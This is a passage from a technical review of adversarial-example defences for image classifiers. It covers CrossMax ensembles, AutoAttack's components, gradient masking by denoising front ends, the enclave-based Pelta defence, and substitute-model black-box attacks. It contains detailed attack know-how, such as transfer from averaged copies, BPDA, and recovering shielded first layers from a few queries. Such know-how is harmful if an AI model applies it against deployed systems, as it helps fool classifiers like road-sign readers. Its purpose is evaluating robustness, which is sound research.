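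The final value for "dog" has no gradient. "Dog" is the top class in the first four layers, so step 1 subtracts its score from itself there, and the result stays zero even if a small change to the image changes the score.

The cat's value of −2.0 depends only on the cat and dog scores in layer 2. The ship's value depends on the ship and dog scores in layer 3, where the ship came third, and in layer 1, which supplied the maximum in step 2. Six of the fifteen scores have a nonzero derivative, whereas all fifteen would under averaging. In a full ensemble of 54 layers and ten classes, each class's final value depends on at most four scores, so at least 500 of the 540 scores have a derivative of zero.

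Part of the remaining gradient points the wrong way. Lowering layer 1's score for "ship" lowers the maximum that step 2 subtracts, which raises the final value for "ship". An attacker who follows the gradient to get the answer "ship" will therefore make layer 1 less likely to output "ship" and more likely to output "dog".

The picture is still vulnerable, but "dog" wins as long as three layers score it highest, because its value then stays at zero, the maximum for any class. The attacker has to change the top class in two more layers. The gradient can help with that, but it works on only one or two layers at a time and doesn't account for how each step affects the others. New random noise on the next pass may also change which layer comes third.

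### The results that made the defence look strong

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their models with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, at a budget of 8/255. Their strongest model combined three of these networks by applying CrossMax a second time. None of the models in this table had adversarial training.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy after both attacks |
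|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, multi-resolution input only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| CIFAR-10, with CrossMax over the layers | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10, three such networks | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-100, three such networks | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |

The reported robust accuracy of 71.88% would have put the defence third on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. On CIFAR-100, the defence appeared to beat the leader's score of about 42.7% by five percentage points. A little adversarial training raised the reported accuracy to 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100. That training used single-step FGSM, which can itself produce a network with misleading gradients.

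The last two columns differ because they count successes differently. The paper defines robust accuracy as the network's accuracy on attacked images that are fed back into it. The noise is new on that second pass, so the network presumably got some images right that had fooled it during the attack. The last column is what AutoAttack recorded during the attack, which is the harsher count. By that count, the CIFAR-100 model is five points behind the leader instead of five points ahead. The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 images, which gives the 71.88% a standard error of about four points.

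To check for gradient masking, the researchers replaced CrossMax with a plain average on a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% to 40.62%. They argued that it would have fallen much further if CrossMax's sorting had been hiding the gradient. But the averaged version kept the random inputs, which can also hide the gradient, and the attack on each version used that version's own gradients. A more revealing test would be to make adversarial examples on the averaged version and try them on the CrossMax version.

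### Attacking an averaged copy

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Gradient masking all-at-once*. They first looked for signs of masking by plotting the loss around an image, and found a jagged surface like that of k-WTA. They also ran a unit test that plants adversarial examples and checks whether an attack finds them. The attack passed 60% of the time, while a reliable one should pass almost every time.

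They then attacked the defence in stages. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, after a later correction.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Transfer from a copy that averages the scores | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% |
| Best of two attacks | 10.9% |

The largest single drop in accuracy came from replacing CrossMax with averaging in the attacker's copy of the model. The defence still used CrossMax, but averaging gave the attacker a derivative for every layer's scores. This works for the same reason BPDA does, because if most layers score the wrong class highest, both voting rules will usually output that class. EOT then averaged out some of the noise in the inputs.

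On CIFAR-100, the attacks cut accuracy from 48% to 14%. Zhang and colleagues used 100 test images, so a result of 11% has a standard error of about three percentage points. Sampling error could therefore explain the difference between the last two rows of the table, but not the fall from 61.8% to 10.9%. Without adversarial training, the defence is far less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, which keeps about 44% accuracy.

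*Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, a program published on GitHub, isolates the effect of the voting rule. It trains ten networks and combines them either by averaging or with CrossMax. The CrossMax ensemble kept about 77% accuracy when PGD attacked it directly, but only about 2% on adversarial examples made on the averaging ensemble.

That result also casts doubt on an experiment in the original paper. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten networks and tried CrossMax with and without each subtraction. At 4/255, accuracy under attack was 4% with the first subtraction alone and 22% with both. The second subtraction reverses part of the gradient, so it may have raised accuracy largely by weakening the attack.

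### An attack that broke its own limit

The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy close to zero, partly because of a programming error. Fort (2025) describes the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Fort had tried to reproduce the attack with a program that tracked the size of every perturbation, got different results, and then read the attackers' code.

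The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Each round kept every pixel within 8/255 of its starting value, but the next round treated the output as the original image, so the total change allowed grew by 8/255 each time. A pixel that started at 0.500 could reach 0.531 in the first round and 0.563 in the second. Fort measured largest changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the total change could reach 160/255, more than enough to turn any image plain grey, so low accuracy at that point is no evidence against a defence.

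Zhang and Tramèr both acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. With the limit enforced, accuracy was 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures are higher than before the correction, but less than a third of what AutoAttack had measured.

Fort also objects that the attackers tested a weaker model, taken from a public demonstration notebook. Using all 54 layers of a ResNet-152 and attacks that stayed within the limit, Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and called the result preliminary. The objection to the 14% figure may well be fair, but it does little to support the original claim, since 20% is less than half of the 48% first reported and about half of the best adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. Fort's note does not propose a revised design.

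For the master's thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) ran further experiments with the designers' released code. Jabary found the approach promising but concluded that robustness with no trade-offs is still unattainable without adversarial training.

### Why recognisable perturbations were weak evidence

Accuracy figures were not the only argument for the defence. Attacks on an ordinary network usually look like noise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan let an attack on their defence change pixels by up to 128/255, it turned a pear into two apples and a white cloud into a snowy mountain. For each of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, 400 gradient steps turned a plain grey square into a recognisable picture. Their working hypothesis was that a model is robust if the attacks on it typically make sense to people.

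Earlier work gave them some reason to think so. Researchers had seen the same effect, known as perceptually aligned gradients, in adversarially trained networks. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) also found it under randomized smoothing, which gives provable robustness. These findings show that robust models can have aligned gradients, but they do not rule out aligned gradients in a model that is easy to fool.

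Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the converse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained networks on clean images only, with a penalty whenever the input gradient pointed away from a reference gradient. The best references came from a diffusion model. They took the model's direction for making a noisy image a more likely example of a given class, and subtracted its direction for making the image more likely in general. The difference points towards the features of that class.

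On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way was 78.56% accurate on clean images and 23.97% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. Under the same attack, an ordinary network scored zero and a PGD-trained one scored 37.59%. Training with cruder references, such as the direction towards the average image of a class, gave between 7.51% and 13.50%. A stronger penalty made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust. Aligned gradients can therefore come with real robustness, but you can't tell how much just from seeing that the gradients are recognisable.

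The pictures from the ensemble could also come from the way the defence processes its inputs, and an experiment in the original paper supports this explanation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked a standard, undefended version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. A plain attack towards "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge" produced noise. When they added random noise and small shifts during the attack, and built the perturbation from layers at many resolutions, the result showed recognisable buildings, although CLIP was no more robust than before. Noise, shifts and low resolutions favour broad shapes over fine patterns, and the defence applies all three to every input, so its gradients could look meaningful for that reason alone.

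A recognisable gradient direction also leaves other directions untested. If following the gradient draws a mountain, a smaller and less recognisable change may still fool the classifier. Most of the striking pictures used a budget sixteen times the standard one, or no limit at all.

Fort has since suggested that some successful attacks on the stronger model should not count as failures. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed two attacked images with a short list of classes. Most people took the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain, as the model had. The point is reasonable, since Bartoldson and colleagues found such changes in about a tenth of cases. But two chosen images and a limited list of answers cannot show how often this happened with the stronger model, and a tenth of cases would explain only a small part of the drop from 48%.

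## A denoising front end that passed the standard tests

AutoAttack measured 70.64% accuracy for DiffPure and 61.8% for the CrossMax ensemble, but stronger attacks later reduced those figures to about 42% and 10.9%. Both defences are elaborate and randomised. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) described a simpler design whose accuracy AutoAttack overestimated by much more. They put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and briefly trained only the denoiser. In the most extreme case, they used adversarially trained classifiers and chose at random among three such models for each query. AutoAttack measured 90.8% accuracy, but a different attack reduced it to 18.2%.

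### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed unreliable tests on three habits: running PGD with a fixed step size, using only the cross-entropy loss, and relying on a single kind of attack. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

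- APGD with cross-entropy is PGD with an automatic step size.
- APGD with the DLR loss aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. It uses gradients to approximate that boundary by a flat surface.
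- Square uses no gradients, only the model's scores.

APGD starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget, so it can cross the whole permitted region at once. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the highest loss found has not increased since the last check and the step size was not changed at that check. After each halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

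The DLR loss keeps oversized logits from weakening an attack, because multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD reduced accuracy to 89.48% with cross-entropy and to 0% with DLR.

The fourth attack, from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses random search. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by plus or minus the full budget. It then picks a random square, sets the shift in each colour channel inside it to plus or minus the full budget, and queries the model for its scores. It keeps the square only if the true class's lead over the best wrong class is smaller than the smallest lead so far. The squares shrink as the search goes on. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries per image.

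### Why it became the standard, and where it fell short

Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 models without random components, taken from recent papers, and did not need to adapt it to any of the defences. For 48 of the models, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. RobustBench adopted the package for its leaderboard, and by the end of 2023 the papers behind the package had about 2,500 citations.

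*RobustBlack* (2024) compared AutoAttack scores with the success rates of 14 black-box attacks and found that models that resisted AutoAttack better usually resisted the black-box attacks better too. The pattern did not hold among the best four models. The top-ranked one, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, did worse against black-box attacks than the models ranked just below it.

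Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and their own results include a network whose robustness it overestimated. On the adversarially trained k-WTA network, FAB failed on every image, Square reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and AutoAttack's four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. The finite-difference attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16%.

Randomized models need a different version of the attack. Because their output varies between runs, an attack that stops exactly at the decision boundary may fail on the next run, so Croce and Hein dropped FAB. They averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step (EOT) and changed Square to keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 passes. This version lowered robust accuracy below the published figures for all nine randomized models they tested, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

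However, the software package's version for random models contains only APGD with EOT. Running the standard version on a random model produces a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues describe as easy to miss. They write that they had applied AutoAttack to a randomised defence without knowing that the attack could fail.

The package also uses a single evaluation to decide whether an image is adversarial. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 20 evaluations instead and kept the candidate image with the lowest accuracy. The attack's success rate on diffusion purifiers rose by up to 10 points.

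### The front end

Boytsov and colleagues used DnCNN, a convolutional network designed to remove random noise from photographs. It has a skip connection, which carries the input past the network's layers and adds it to their result. The front end therefore computes

f(x) = x + r(x)

where r(x) is a learned correction. The classifier h then labels f(x).

The front end learned through ordinary adversarial training, except that the classifier's weights stayed frozen and the learning rate was around 10⁻⁶. Training lasted at most one pass through the data, while adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally takes dozens. The front end barely altered the images, and accuracy without an attack stayed the same.

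The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 models on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The classifiers had only ordinary training, so their true accuracy under attack should be close to zero in every row.

| Model | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square | Finite-difference PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91% | 0% | not run | 1% | 3% | not run |
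| One classifier, front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Three classifiers, random choice | 92% | 2% | not run | 76% | 66% | not run |
| Three classifiers, front ends, random choice | 91% | 89% | 70% (with Square) | 74% | 64% | 3% |

In the second row, even with five restarts, PGD lowered accuracy by only three points. The BPDA attack treated the front end as the identity function and took its gradient from the classifier alone. It fooled the model on every image in ten steps.

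The full AutoAttack package would have exposed this single model, because its Square attack reduced the model's accuracy to 1%. Boytsov and colleagues applied the same recipe to several convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the front end masked the gradient every time.

### Why a random choice defeats Square

The last two rows of the table describe systems that pick one of three separately trained models for each query. These systems stop Square with or without front ends, but they stop PGD only with them.

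Square compares each score with the best one so far, but here the two scores may come from different models. Suppose the true class leads by 2 on model A, 5 on model B and 8 on model C. If the first query goes to A, the attack records a lead of 2. It then tries a square that lowers the lead by 0.3 on all three models. The new lead would be 1.7 on A, 4.7 on B and 7.7 on C. Only the lead on A is below the recorded 2, so the attack has a two-in-three chance of discarding a useful change.

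It can also keep a harmful square. If B answered first, the record is 5. A square that raises every lead by 0.2 then looks like a large improvement if A answers next, because the lead appears to fall to 2.2. Averaging 20 passes would reduce the noise in this example to a standard deviation of about 0.55, still larger than the real gain of 0.3.

PGD copes better with the random choice because it does not compare scores from one step to the next. Each step follows the gradient of whichever model comes up, and the three plain classifiers turned out to share many adversarial examples. That was partly because they had the same architecture. Boytsov and colleagues checked this by building ensembles from a ResNet-152, a wide ResNet and a vision transformer, all adversarially trained and without front ends:

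| Training budget | PGD on each model, average | PGD on the ensemble | AutoAttack on the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 67% | 42% |
| 8/255 | 52% | 64% | 47% |

Plain PGD now overstated the ensemble's accuracy, but AutoAttack with averaged gradients did not. AutoAttack can therefore handle a random choice among quite different models, as long as their gradients are usable. It failed on the earlier ensembles because the front ends had spoiled the gradients it averaged.

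### Adding adversarially trained classifiers

The gap grew when the classifiers behind the front ends were adversarially trained. In this experiment the attacks ran one after another, so each column counts every image on which any attack so far had succeeded. For the last column, Boytsov and colleagues made adversarial examples on the classifiers alone and passed them through the whole system.

| Model and training budget | No attack | After gradient attacks | After Square as well | Transfer from the classifiers |
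|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| One model, 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Three models, 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Three models, 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

On 500 images, the 90.8% has a margin of error of 2.5 points at the 99% level, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. It is also far above the 73.71% of the best network by Bartoldson and colleagues. RobustBench does not accept randomized models, so the ensemble could not have entered the leaderboard, but a paper could still report such a score.

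Even the single models scored too high. The one trained at 2/255 has no random component and kept 41.0% accuracy under all four attacks, nearly three times its accuracy under the transfer attack. Classifiers trained at the full 8/255 have some real robustness, and their 43.6% is close to the figure for the network by Mądry and colleagues. The front end hid the difference between a fairly robust classifier and a weak one, and the weaker ensemble scored higher under AutoAttack.

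### The evidence for masking

Boytsov and colleagues first note that, as the attack budget grows, accuracy falls quickly for ordinary adversarially trained networks but slowly for networks with a front end. Even when the attacker may change every pixel from black to white, accuracy with a front end stays above zero, whereas a working attack would reduce it to zero.

Attacks that used less information also did more damage. Finite-difference PGD reduced the single ResNet-18's accuracy to 5% after ten steps, while PGD with the exact gradient left it at 88% after 50. On networks with conventional adversarial training and no front end, the exact gradient was more effective. A ResNet-18 kept 42% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 53% under the finite-difference version, and ordinary PGD also did more damage to two larger ResNets.

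The success of BPDA narrows the fault down to the front end. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD receives is

∇ₓL = g + Jᵀg

where g is the gradient of the loss at the classifier's input and J holds the derivatives of the correction r. The first term arrives through the skip connection. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) splits the gradient of a residual network into paths in the same way, and one of those paths always bypasses the layers. BPDA keeps g and drops the second term, and it fools the model every time. The second term must therefore be overwhelming a perfectly good gradient.

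### What remains unexplained

None of the usual causes of hidden gradients applies. The front end contains no rounding or compression, a single model makes no random choices, and the network is not especially deep. It also has skip connections and batch normalisation, which designers add to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding.

The researchers also looked for numerical faults by tracing the gradients of ResNet-152 models through 50 steps of PGD. They found no infinite or undefined values. Between 10% and 30% of the entries were smaller than 0.01, with or without the front end, so the gradient had not vanished as it does after distillation. The only difference they reported was that the front-end models had more extreme values, by one or two orders of magnitude.

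A correction can be tiny and still have large derivatives. For example, suppose a front end adds r(x) = 0.001 · sin(10,000x) to a single pixel x. The correction never exceeds 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, so the image looks the same. But the slope of x + r(x) is 1 + 10 · cos(10,000x), which swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign at about 47% of points. A finite difference across a distance of 0.01 averages out the ripples and gives a slope between 0.8 and 1.2. Ripples like these would explain why both BPDA and finite-difference PGD succeeded and why the gradient values were extreme, although Boytsov and colleagues did not show that their front ends have this shape.

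The training set-up suggests a plausible reason for such ripples. A front end that hardly changes the image cannot make a frozen classifier much more robust, but it can lower the training loss by making PGD's perturbations less harmful. Networks trained on FGSM images learned to lower their loss in the same way, but they still failed under multi-step attacks, and PGD training was supposed to prevent this problem. It is still unclear why less than one pass over the training data at a tiny learning rate should bring it back on every dataset and architecture tried.

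### Could a random ensemble still be useful?

Boytsov and colleagues present the work mainly as a test of AutoAttack rather than a new defence, but the version published in 2025 ends by considering whether random ensembles could be a practical defence. The argument for them applies to attackers who can only query the model. Choosing at random among three plain classifiers raised accuracy under the Square attack from 1% to 76% without reducing accuracy on clean images, and it requires running only one model per query.

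Using several models helps only if they differ. On ImageNet, three plain ResNet-18s had 2% accuracy under the Square attack, the same as one alone, perhaps because all three used the same pretrained weights. With separately trained front ends, the three kept 48% accuracy, which finite-difference PGD reduced to 33%. That attack used only ten steps and one restart, so more of either would probably reduce accuracy further.

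Attackers can also exploit repeated attempts, as they can with diffusion purifiers, because an image that fools just one of the three models gets a wrong answer a third of the time. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) offers an alternative that uses no randomness and shapes the scores to mislead query attacks. In its own tests, attacks succeeded less often and clean accuracy did not fall, but each prediction took about 15% more computing time.

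The random choice adds little protection against an attacker who has the weights. BPDA reduced the ResNet-18 ensemble's accuracy to 3%, and the adversarially trained ensembles were at most three percentage points more accurate under the transfer attack than the corresponding single models. An attacker without the weights might get a similar result by training a classifier of the same type, since the front end passes the perturbation through almost unchanged.

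## Pelta: keeping gradients in secure hardware

The defences described so far let the attacker read the model's weights and relied on gradients that were wrong, noisy, zero or hard to compute. Pelta leaves the gradient intact but computes part of it in a protected area of the processor that the attacker cannot read. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) reported that this raised a large network's accuracy under PGD from 1.2% to 99.2%. But the attacker in those tests replaced the hidden part of the calculation with random numbers. Nobody appears to have published a direct attack on Pelta, although attacks on similar systems and a short calculation suggest that a better-prepared attacker would defeat it.

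### Attacks from inside a shared model

In federated learning, many devices train one model together without sharing their data. Each device trains its own copy on local data and sends the resulting update to a server. The server combines the updates and sends the new model back to every device.

Every participant therefore has the full model. A dishonest participant can copy it from their device's memory, run PGD on it, and expect the adversarial examples to work on the other devices, which run the same weights. Queyrut and colleagues give the example of a participant who designs stickers for road signs so that vehicles using the shared model misread them. They assume that the attacker follows the training protocol and reads only what is on the attacker's own device.

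A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated part of a processor whose memory the device's owner and operating system cannot access. Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone are common examples. A model's owner can check remotely that the device is in an approved state before sending the model to the enclave.

Putting the whole network in the enclave would hide every gradient, but it could make the network run up to 50 times slower, according to *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The network may also not fit. Queyrut and colleagues designed Pelta for TrustZone, where an enclave may have no more than 30 MB of memory, while large transformers often need more than 500 MB.

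### Hiding the first layers

Pelta puts only the first few operations of the network in the enclave, along with their weights, intermediate results and derivatives. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

∇ₓL = Jᵀδ

where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of the hidden layers, and J holds the derivatives of that output with respect to the pixels. The attacker can compute δ from the open layers but does not have J.

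For example, the large vision transformer ViT-L/16 cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers. The attacker can use δ to tell which changes to those numbers would raise the loss, but not which pixel changes would produce them.

The enclave has to hold the model's first layers, not just one in the middle. During training, each layer uses the gradient from the layer after it to update its weights. If only the fifth layer were in the enclave, the enclave would have to pass a correct gradient back to the fourth layer in ordinary memory. The attacker could read it there and backpropagate through the remaining layers to the pixels. When the enclave holds the first layers, no open layer comes before them, so it never has to release the gradient they produce.

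Queyrut and colleagues estimate that the shield for ViT-L/16 takes 15.16 MB and covers 1.34% of the model. For BiT-M-R101x3, a large convolutional network, they estimate only 65 KB. That looks too low, because the weights of the first convolution alone take about 113 KB, and that layer's output for a single 224 by 224 image takes about 9.6 MB. Shielding both networks at once would then need about 25 MB, not the reported 16 MB or less.

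### Results with a random stand-in

Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber simulated the enclave by withholding the hidden values from the attacks, rather than running Pelta on a real one. Their released code runs on a data-centre graphics card. They expected each switch into or out of the enclave to take between microseconds and a few milliseconds, but left speed tests for later work.

They tested each network on 1,000 images that it classified correctly without an attack, so accuracy starts at 100%. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 0.031.

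| Model | PGD, no shield | PGD, shield | APGD, no shield | APGD, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-164 | 0.0% | 82.7% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |

Without J, the attacker enlarged δ to the size of the image using a transposed convolution, which spreads each value over a block of pixels. The attacker used random weights and did not train them to imitate the hidden layers. BPDA can work with an approximate derivative, but this one was almost unrelated to the real layer.

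On ViT-L/16, the resulting attack was about as weak as random noise. The network classified 99.2% of images correctly under PGD with the shield, and 99.5% in a separate test that used random changes within the same size limit. The 99.2% therefore shows that the attacker's guess was useless, and is little evidence of how the network would do against a good guess.

The attacks did more damage to the convolutional networks. Queyrut and colleagues explain that the layers Pelta hides in BiT preserve the image's spatial layout in their output, so even a crude enlargement of δ puts some of the gradient in the right place. They suggest hiding more layers in such networks.

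APGD was more effective than PGD on every shielded network in the table, perhaps partly because it depends less on an accurate gradient. PGD took 20 steps of 0.00155, which add up to exactly the budget of 0.031, so a pixel reached the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. APGD's much larger first steps let it find some adversarial examples by trial and error.

The researchers also shielded an ensemble that picks ViT-L/16 or BiT at random for each image. They attacked it using a weighted sum of both networks' gradients. Under this attack, the ensemble's accuracy was 27.2% with no shield and 98.8% with both networks shielded. Shielding only ViT-L/16 gave 49.7%, because the attack then concentrated on BiT, which classified 0.3% of the images correctly. *Pelta*, an earlier workshop paper (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023), had tested the defence only on an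 ensemble of this kind.

### Using public weights for the hidden layers

Queyrut and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the weights in the hidden layers. But developers often fine-tune a public pretrained model for their own task. An attacker can download the same pretrained model and use its first layers as a stand-in for the hidden ones. The researchers listed this as a question for future work and noted that the defender could prevent it by training new first layers.

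Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tried a similar approach on systems that keep part of a network in an enclave to prevent theft. Their attacker copies the exposed weights into a public model with the same architecture, keeping the public model's weights in place of the hidden ones. The attacker then queries the protected model and trains the copy on the outputs. The number of queries is less than 1% of the number of training images.

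Serdab, which hides the first four layers, was the system most like Pelta in their tests. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the stolen copy was 93.94% accurate, compared with 95.91% when no layers were hidden and 19.88% when every layer was. Hiding the first layers worked much better for a ResNet-34 on the same dataset, where the copy was only 30.88% accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also made adversarial examples on the stolen copies, using seven steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03, and tried them on the protected networks. With SOTER, a system that hides a random fifth of the layers, the examples fooled the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 99.73% of the time. With the whole network hidden, they succeeded only 9.12% of the time. (The success rates printed for Serdab repeat figures from a different measurement, so they cannot be used.)

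They then hid more and more layers, starting from the input, until the attack did no better than against a fully hidden network. In 17 of 20 combinations of network and dataset, they had to hide the entire network. This is the closest published evidence on Pelta's approach, and it suggests that hiding only the first few layers gives little protection against an attacker who has public weights.

Public weights can also help an attacker recover disguised weights. ShadowNet, another of the systems, adds random masks to a layer's filters and shuffles their order before they leave the enclave. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the filters from each other in pairs. When two filters had the same mask, it cancelled out and left values with a much smaller spread, which showed that the masks matched. They then matched each recovered filter to the most similar one in the public model, which put more than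 95% of them back in the right place.

An attacker may not need the fine-tuned weights. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attacks fine-tuned vision transformers using only the public models they came from. Since the public model has no output for the new task, the attack changes the image to make the model's internal representation as different as possible from that of the original image. It measures the difference by the cosine similarity between the two representations of each patch, and searches for the layers where it can make this similarity lowest.

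Across ten datasets, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, at a budget of 10/255. A participant attacking Pelta would have more information, because Pelta hides only the first layers of the fine-tuned model. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) likewise found that the public weights were as useful to an attacker as all the other information about how the target was made. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) extends such attacks to forcing a particular wrong answer.

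Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were more vulnerable when the developer had used a method such as LoRA, which freezes the public weights and trains small additions to them. With LoRA, the patch projection that Pelta hides in a vision transformer would normally stay unchanged, so the enclave would be protecting weights that anyone can download.

### Working out the hidden layers from their output

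Training new first layers would make the public weights less useful to an attacker, but the attacker could train substitutes for those layers. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained such substitutes in *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks*. In split learning, users keep the first and last layers of a network and a server runs the middle ones. The attacking server trains its own input layers to produce outputs like those the users send, then combines them with the middle layers to make adversarial examples. The training takes a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled images, which need not resemble the users' data. The paper reports that the attack was highly effective and needed few resources.

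Pelta's attacker has an advantage over that server, which never sees the users' images. The open layers need the enclave's output as their input, so the attacker can choose an image, feed it to the enclave and read the result. *TBNet* (2024), which proposes another way to protect models with an enclave, assumes that attackers can read such transfers.

For a vision transformer, the attacker may not have to train anything. The hidden part multiplies the pixel values xₚ of each patch by a matrix E and adds a constant cₚ that depends on the patch's position:

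zₚ = xₚE + cₚ

If the attacker submits an image whose input values are all zero, they can read every cₚ from the output. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values, so the attacker needs 768 different patches to solve for E. A 224 by 224 image contains 196 patches, all multiplied by the same E, so four images of random noise contain 784. After submitting these five images, the attacker can compute the missing part of the gradient as δEᵀ and run ordinary PGD.

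Queyrut and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot recover the hidden values with certainty, because each shield covers either two learned operations or one that cannot be inverted. But the gradient depends only on the combined effect of these operations. In the vision transformer, the attacker does not need to know which part of cₚ comes from the position embedding. BiT rescales its weights before using them, and the output reveals the rescaled weights, which are the ones the gradient depends on. The ResNets' shield ends with a ReLU, but the values that pass through it still depend linearly on the pixels.

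They also argue that training a stand-in becomes harder as the defender hides more of the model, and that the attacker has little time before the server sends out a new version. Hiding several nonlinear layers would defeat this simple calculation. But Pelta hides very little of each model, and an attacker could run five images in seconds.

### Later designs and the limits of enclaves

Recent work on splitting models between an enclave and a graphics card, such as *TensorShield* (2025) and *MirageNet* (2026), is mainly about protecting the model itself. TEESlice, by Li and colleagues, splits the model before training on private data. It keeps a public model outside the enclave and trains small private additions that run only inside it, so the exposed weights contain nothing learned from private data.

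Zhang and colleagues, who introduced TEESlice, found that transferred PGD examples fooled a protected ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 14.99% of the time, close to the 9.12% for a fully hidden network. The attack by Zheng and colleagues would be a harder test because it needs only the public model that TEESlice leaves exposed.

All these designs depend on the enclave's contents staying secret. Queyrut and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from information such as timing or memory activity. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) cites two such attacks on neural networks in enclaves: *HyperTheft*, which steals weights, and *CipherSteal*, which steals inputs. Both exploit changes in encrypted memory, so they may not work against TrustZone. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) warns more generally against assuming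 that an enclave can resist someone who has captured the device. This warning applies to federated learning, where the attacker already owns the device.

Some newer graphics cards can protect an entire model without the slowdown of an ordinary enclave, but Li and colleagues put the price of one, the Nvidia H100, at about $30,000 in June 2024, more than 15 times that of a consumer card without this feature. Even complete protection would hide only the model's internal values. Queyrut and colleagues say that Pelta offers no defence against black-box attacks, and a participant can query the copy on their own device as often as they like.

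## Prediction-only access: attacks that need no gradient

A company that sells predictions usually keeps its model on its own server. A customer sends an image and gets back a label, often with a probability for each class. An attacker with only this access has no weights to run PGD with and no enclave to probe. But they can send chosen images and use the replies to train a copy of the model, estimate its gradient, or search for an adversarial example directly.

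### Training a substitute

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers that they had trained on the services of MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The attack used only the top label. Amazon also returned probabilities, but the researchers ignored them. The attack has five steps:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as 100 handwritten digits.
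2. Send them to the service and record the labels.
3. Train a local model, the substitute, on the labelled images.
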